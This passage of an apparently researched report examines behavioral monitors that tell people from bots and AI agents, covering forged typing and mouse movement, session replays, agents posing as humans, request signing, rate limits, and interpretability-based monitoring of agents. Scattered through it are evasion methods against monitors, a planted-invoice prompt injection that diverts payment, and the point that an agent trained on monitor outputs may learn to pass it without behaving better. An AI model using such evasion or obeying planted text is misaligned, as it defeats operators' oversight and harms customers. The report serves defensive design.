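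Sites can't easily measure the problem either. The Bureau of Internet Accessibility's *Analytics Tools Can't Track Screen Readers* explains that browsers don't report screen reader use, and that tracking it would amount to tracking disability. W3C says disabled people are generally reluctant to disclose such information online and usually oppose having to register for an exemption. *Access Technology Detection as an App Permission*, an article on the National Federation of the Blind's site, suggests letting users decide which apps may detect their assistive technology, but those who kept the information private would still risk a false alarm. A company could instead measure the monitor's error rate on consenting disabled testers before release.

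### Agents with permission

When a legitimate customer uses an AI agent to book a flight, a monitor can correctly recognize that the agent isn't human and still lead the site to turn the customer away.

Better recognition of agents doesn't solve this, because some agents act for customers. Suppose another 3% of the million sessions come from customers' agents. A monitor that caught every agent and never flagged a person would raise 40,000 alarms, but only 10,000 would be for unwanted agents. If the site blocked every flagged session, three-quarters of the blocked sessions would be from customers' agents.

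Behavior is weak evidence of permission, because a customer's shopping agent and a scraper may run on the same software and click in the same way. The agent's task may be more informative, since a single purchase with the customer's own card is less suspicious than thousands of login attempts. Blocking all agents could also encourage companies to make their legitimate agents act more like people, which would make monitoring harder.

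An agent could help a blind customer use a badly designed site, so a ban on agents might remove the customer's best way to use it. W3C describes digital certificates that can show a person authorized an access attempt, but they also reveal the person's identity, so they are unsuitable where people need to stay anonymous.

### What the monitor records

A monitor that needs more evidence to catch imitators must record more of what legitimate visitors do. Those records can reveal more than whether a visitor is human. *Keystroke Dynamics: Concepts, Techniques, and Applications* (2023) describes research that used typing patterns to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from people without it. Behavioral monitors can also identify people without their knowledge. Eberz considers this less worrying when users first say who they are, as at a login, because the monitor then only confirms the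 identity they gave. That safeguard is missing when a website monitors anonymous visitors.

Most scripts that collect typing or mouse data probably don't serve security. In their crawl of popular websites, Bara and colleagues found 2,913 scripts that sent such data to a server, but could confirm only 50 as behavioral biometrics. Many of the others produced heatmaps or replays of visits for website owners. Confirmed behavioral biometrics appeared on 4.55% of the bank sites' login pages, compared with 0.65% of their main pages. Vendors often obscure their code, so a visitor is unlikely to find out what a script is for.

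A monitor's purpose affects how the law treats it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats behavioral data as biometric if processing it allows or confirms a person's unique identification. It prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A monitor that verifies an enrolled typist can easily fall under that rule. The operator of a monitor that only separates people from programs has a better argument that the rule does not apply, although the regulation's general duties would usually still cover the data collected.

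Bara and colleagues want the law to require companies to disclose their use of behavioral biometrics, and they recommend independent audits, limits on how long companies keep the data, and a way to opt out. They also suggest processing raw timings on the visitor's own device and sending only less revealing summaries. Disclosure and deletion should reduce a monitor's accuracy very little. The opt-out is harder to reconcile with security because an impostor could use it too, so a company would need another check for everyone who opted out. Summaries would protect visitors better if the data leaked, but they could omit the small differences that a monitor needs to catch a careful imitator.

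An operator that monitors its own agents doesn't have to record anyone's typing. But its logs can still contain customers' messages and files, so it too has to decide who may read the logs and how long to keep them.

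## Which defenses make imitation harder or matter less?

A company that faces better imitation can train its monitor on forgeries, or look for evidence that is harder to forge than behavior. Both can help a lot, but how much they help depends on what the imitator can do. Limits on what any visitor or agent may do are more dependable, because they still work when the monitor detects nothing.

### Training on forgeries

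A monitor trained only on human behavior often fails to recognize forgeries. In *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse*, Acien, Morales and colleagues (2020) measured how much adding forgeries to the training data helps. They used about 5,000 mouse movements from 58 people and 10,000 forged ones, each running from one click to the next. A detector trained only on the human movements was right 60% to 66% of the time, depending on which measurements it used. A closely related detector trained on both was right 90% to 98% of the time.

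Adding measurements helped the detector only when its training data included forgeries. When Acien and colleagues combined their two sets of measurements, the detector trained only on human movements fell from 66% to 60%, while the one trained on both human and forged movements improved from 97% to 98%. The researchers split the movements at random, so the same 58 people probably appeared in both the training and test data, and the 98% may be optimistic for a real website.

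They also tested four neural networks that had trained against only one of the two kinds of forgery. On the other kind, the networks were right 57%, 74%, 81% and 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The network that did best on the unfamiliar forgeries was not the best on the familiar ones, so a company that chose a network by its score on familiar forgeries could have picked one that was right 99.9% of the time on those but only 74% of the time on the others.

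*BeCAPTCHA-Type* (DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test on typing, with data from 168,000 people. The detectors judged stretches of 30 keystrokes from people who were not in the training data. A detector trained only on human typing did no better than guessing. The next table shows the share of correct decisions for two detectors trained on one kind of forgery and then tested on the same kind and on a new kind. Half of the samples were forged.

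| People in the training data | Random forest, same kind | Random forest, new kind | Neural network, same kind | Neural network, new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94% | 84% | 53% | 48% |
| 100 | 98% | 68% | 76% | 66% |
| 500 | 100% | 51% | 100% | 99% |

With more training data, the random forest became perfect at detecting the kind of forgery it was trained on, but useless against new kinds. It had apparently learned the quirks of one kind of forgery instead of what separates people from programs. A company that tested only on the familiar kind would have seen steady improvement. The neural network did far better on new kinds, but only when trained on data from 500 people. With data from 20, it did no better than chance even on the familiar kind.

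The results also depended on the order of the two kinds of forgery. When DeAlcala and colleagues swapped them, the random forest improved from 88% to 94% on the new kind as the data grew, and the network reached 100%.

Lotto and colleagues tested only a random forest on unfamiliar forgeries, leaving open whether other detectors would handle them better. These results suggest that a neural detector may, given enough data. But DeAlcala and colleagues did not include the forgeries that were generally hardest to detect in this test, and the two kinds they did use may share a flaw that the network learned to detect.

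Lotto and colleagues offer a partial solution. Their dozen kinds of forgery fell into a few families, and a detector trained on one member of a family usually recognized the others. A company could therefore train on one kind of forgery from each family instead of collecting every variant. Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle, since their random forest took about 90 milliseconds per decision on a desktop processor. The detector may still miss forgeries from a family that nobody has thought of.

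Detectors trained on forgeries are still easier to fool when the forger has data on the target. *Towards liveness detection in keystroke dynamics* (González, Calot and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector trained with forgeries to check whether a live person produced the typing. *Dataset for Towards Liveness Detection in Keystroke Dynamics* (González) reports results for three collections of English and Spanish typing. When the forger had only population data, the detector wrongly accepted 1% to 2% of forgeries and wrongly rejected 1% to 2% of real typing. When the forger had data on the target, the detector accepted about 15% of the most successful kind of forgery, two to three times the rate for earlier kinds.

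A 15% acceptance rate is still much lower than the 87.75% that Rahman, Balagani and Phoha reached against a verifier with no such training. The forgeries and the data differed, so the gap does not measure the benefit of training, but it does suggest that a check for forged typing is worth adding to a check of who is typing. Lotto and colleagues took their human typing and five of their kinds of forgery from the same collection, so their work overlaps with this result.

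### Recognizing a replay

The simplest way to imitate a user is to replay a recording of their real behavior. The replay passes any test of whether the behavior looks human, because a human produced it. But people never repeat themselves exactly, so a monitor can look for sessions that match an earlier one too closely.

An exact match between the keystroke timings of two logins is strong evidence that one was copied, if the clock is fine enough. Suppose an eight-character password produces 15 independent timings, each equally likely to take any of 20 values. The chance of typing it the same way twice is 1 in 20¹⁵, which is effectively zero. If a browser reports time so coarsely that each timing can take only two values, the chance rises to 1 in 2¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. A site that compared each of a million logins a day with one earlier attempt would then get about 30 exact matches a day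 from honest users.

An attacker may also change the recording slightly, so the monitor has to look for close copies as well as exact ones. *How effective is mouse dynamics against web bots* reports good results for this with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses one recording in time to line it up with another before comparing them. This method was essential for catching recordings replayed on the site where they were made. A simple rule about the pattern of clicks was enough to catch recordings replayed on a different site, though detectors trained without labeled examples struggled with them. The paper concludes that no single technique handles every attack.

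Close copies are hardest to identify where honest sessions already look alike. *Machine Learning-Based Defences Against Advanced ‘Session-Replay’ Web Bots* (Sadeghpour, 2023) gives news, banking and gaming sites as examples, because many of their visitors behave in similar ways. *ReMouse Dataset* (Sadeghpour and Vlajic, 2023) notes a related difficulty on sites that the same people visit repeatedly. Someone who checks their bank balance every morning will produce similar sessions, and a strict rule against similarity would flag that person.

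The comparison also requires the site to keep detailed recordings of earlier sessions, which conflicts with the advice to store only summaries. It finds no match if the site never received the original session.

Hazan, Margalit and Rokach (2019), in *Securing keystroke dynamics from replay attacks*, propose a protocol to make intercepted typing data less useful. The customer's computer and the service share a mixture of real and fake snippets of typing data, and the fakes serve as bait for an eavesdropper. They tested the protocol with four verification algorithms on three public typing datasets, and report that it dramatically reduced the possibility of replay with little loss of accuracy for real users. The protocol is designed for attackers who listen in on the exchange, and would probably do less against malware that records the keys as the customer presses them.

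### Evidence from more than one source

An imitator who copies behavior perfectly may still fail a check of something other than behavior. Adding such a check can catch more imitators with fewer extra false alarms than lowering the threshold would. In the earlier example of a website with a million sessions, the monitor caught 40% of imitators at a 2% false-alarm rate, and lowering the threshold to catch 70% meant flagging 10% of legitimate visitors. Suppose the site instead adds a second check that catches half of the imitators, also with 2% false alarms, and flags anyone who fails either check. If the checks' errors are independent, the site catches 70% of imitators and flags just under 4% of legitimate visitors.

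If both checks miss the same imitators, the second adds only false alarms. It may even help an imitator if a good score on one check can make up for a bad score on the other, as seems to have happened with one of the phone detectors that Stanciu, Spolaor and colleagues tested. Requiring a visitor to pass each check separately avoids that problem but gives honest people more chances to fail.

Physical signals provide some of the most independent evidence. Americans for BGU's *BGU Cracks Next-Level Keyboard Hacking* describes research at Ben-Gurion University on a compromised keyboard that sends keystrokes in its victim's style. The researchers proposed checking the keyboard's power consumption, the sound of the keys, and typing errors. Each check caught the attack every time with no false positives. Nir Nissim, who heads the university's malware lab, says that using all three would make an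 organization immune to this and other keystroke attacks, a claim that goes well beyond a test against one attack. Measuring power or sound requires control of the room or the computer, so an employer could use those two checks but a website could not.

A website can check whether the details a browser reports about itself are consistent. Castle, which sells fraud detection, examined four AI agents and found one whose browser reported a Mac in one place and Linux in another. A person's browser would rarely do that, so the mismatch suggests an agent even if its typing and clicking look natural. This fits the finding by Fayolle and colleagues that features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to recognize.

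But a second agent had no such contradictions. Castle could still identify it because the agent's browser drew some unusual characters in a way that suggested a server rather than a home computer. A third agent, Perplexity's Comet, runs on the customer's own machine, so most of what the browser reports is true. Castle recognized Comet by changes it made to the page, but says it is unclear how long those signs will last. Consistency checks are therefore strongest against agents that run in the cloud and misreport where they are running.

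A check that detects an agent may still not show who runs it. Castle could tell that the agent with the contradictory browser was automated, but not which company ran it.

### Prompts that an imitator can't prepare for

An imitator can prepare for a test it can predict. Stefan and colleagues designed their typing monitor to interrupt the user after a suspicious event, such as the computer sending email when nobody has touched the keyboard or mouse. The user must then type a string chosen by a server, which compares the timing with samples from enrollment. They also suggest asking whether the user started the suspicious activity. Malware might intercept the question and fake a yes, but it would also have to type like the user.

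If the server never uses a string twice, an attacker cannot reuse a recording of an earlier answer. But enrollment takes longer, because the monitor needs samples of every string the server will use. In the experiment by Stefan and colleagues, each person typed each string 35 times. At that rate, one new string a day for a year would take 365 × 35 = 12,775 repetitions, or almost 18 hours of typing at five seconds each, before the first check. Stefan and colleagues leave open whether a monitor could work with much less typing.

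Free-text monitors judge how someone types words that the user never enrolled. An unpredictable string is a good defense against replay but a much weaker one against an imitator who can generate typing. Rahman, Balagani and Phoha showed with their forgeries that a program that has learned someone's rhythm can often apply it to new words.

The same idea works for pointer movement. One of Sadeghpour's defenses changes the page between visits so that a recorded session no longer fits it. She considers this particularly hard for an attacker to overcome. It should do little against AI browsing agents, though, because they read the page again before each action. The changes may also make the page harder to use for people who rely on its layout, including many who use assistive technology.

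### Hardware that vouches for a keystroke

The checks so far try to infer where input came from, but a computer could instead prove that a key press came from its keyboard and not from software. Stefan and colleagues describe earlier work, some of it their own, in which the user's computer signs each key event using a security chip called a trusted platform module, and a remote server verifies the signature. A program that reproduces a person's typing rhythm exactly would still fail, because the server relies on the signature rather than the rhythm to determine where the typing came from.

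They say the overhead is reasonable but that the hardware requirements and complexity make the approach impractical in some settings. It would be hardest to use on a public website, because the operator can't choose visitors' computers.

The signature also can't show that a person pressed a key, only that an event came through a keyboard connection. Lotto and colleagues point out that computers trust input devices by default, so a malicious USB device can register as a keyboard and send commands that the computer receives as keyboard input. They describe a campaign in which a criminal group mailed such devices to employees of transportation, insurance and defense organizations. To catch this kind of attack, an organization needs to control which devices its computers accept, or monitor the device itself, as the Ben-Gurion researchers did.

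Dictation software, password managers, remote desktops and AI agents working for customers all produce legitimate input without local key presses. A site that accepted only signed keystrokes would block all of them. That requirement makes more sense for an occasional sensitive step, such as approving a large transfer, than for ordinary browsing.

### Agents that identify themselves

A website that wants to admit some agents doesn't need to recognize them by behavior if they can prove who runs them. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that Cloudflare helped develop, lets them do this with cryptographic signatures. The agent's operator publishes a public key, the agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the site checks the signature. In Castle's example, the signature covers the site's address, the page requested and the name of the service, and it has an expiry time. Someone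 who copied it could not use it on a different site, or on the original one after it expired.

Signatures almost completely solve the problem of bots posing as AI agents. A bot can copy an agent's name but not its signature, so a site that accepts only signed agents could reject these bots without looking at their behavior.

Request signing does nothing about agents that pose as people, because they have no reason to sign. Of the four agents Castle tested, only OpenAI's signed its requests. Castle says the others had a practical reason not to, since sites could easily block agents that were easy to identify. Agents probably won't sign as long as sites treat them worse for it, so a site that wants signatures has to offer something in return, such as fewer interruptions.

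Signatures can still make silent agents easier to find. In the earlier example, a perfect monitor raised 40,000 alarms, 30,000 for customers' agents and 10,000 for unwanted ones. If 80% of the customers' agents sign and the site lets them through, 16,000 alarms remain, and the share for unwanted agents rises from 25% to about 63%.

A valid signature also does not show what the agent is there to do. Castle notes that a request from OpenAI's agent could come from someone automating an ordinary purchase or someone using the same software to guess passwords. Castle therefore advises sites to decide separately what a verified agent may do.

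### Limits that work when detection fails

A site can reduce the harm from imitators its monitor misses by limiting what each one can do. Suppose the 10,000 unwanted agents in the earlier example each try 100 stolen passwords. The monitor catches 40% of the agents, and the remaining 6,000 make 600,000 attempts. If the site limits each session to five attempts, those 6,000 agents make 30,000.

To get the same reduction from detection alone, the monitor would have to catch 97% of the imitators. Under the assumptions behind the earlier table of thresholds, it would also flag about 53% of legitimate sessions. The limit disrupts legitimate use much less, since it affects only honest visitors who get their password wrong more than five times.

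The calculation assumes that the attackers don't open more sessions. To be effective, a limit has to apply to something harder to replace than a session, such as an account or a payment card. Even then, it mainly slows large attacks, since a cap on purchases, for example, won't prevent a single fraudulent order.

When a single action can do the harm, the company needs to restrict that action itself. In the invented invoice example, if the payment system sent money only to accounts that a person had approved, the payment to the thief would have failed however normal the rest of the run looked. But someone would have to approve every supplier's change of bank account, and if requests come too often, people may start approving them without reading them.

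The restriction has to be outside the agent's control. Telling an agent to pay only known suppliers is weak protection, because text planted in an invoice might cause the agent to ignore the instruction. A rule in the payment system still applies regardless of what the agent has read.

Restricting an agent's permissions can also make monitoring easier. An agent with broad permissions can do harm in a few ordinary-looking steps, while one with narrow permissions has to get around the restrictions first, which gives the monitor more to detect, as the UK AI Security Institute's sandbox tests suggest. Restrictions also make the agent less useful, since an agent that can't contact outside servers can't do legitimate work that requires them.

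### Reading an agent's internal activity

Unlike a website, an operator may also have evidence from a language model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes between reading its input and producing its output. The model's choice of action comes from this activity, which might still reflect a theft even if the agent made it look like routine work in its log. Copying normal behavior more closely would not necessarily remove that evidence.

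Tools that read a model's internal activity already exist, and Anthropic used some to audit whether awareness of a test affected a model's choices. Monitors based on such tools are probably not yet reliable enough to be an operator's main defense.

They could still be useful as a second check, because they probably fail for different reasons than a monitor that reads commands. How much they add depends on how often they catch what the other monitor misses, and on how many false alarms they raise.

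Monitors that read a model's internal activity require access to its internals, which a company that rents the model through an online interface usually doesn't have. They may also work better for some kinds of misbehavior than others. A model that is deliberately concealing something may show signs of it internally, but an agent that has mistaken planted instructions for its user's wishes may not, because its internal activity would look like that of an agent doing its job. And if a company used a monitor's outputs to train its agent, the agent could learn to pass the monitor without behaving any better.
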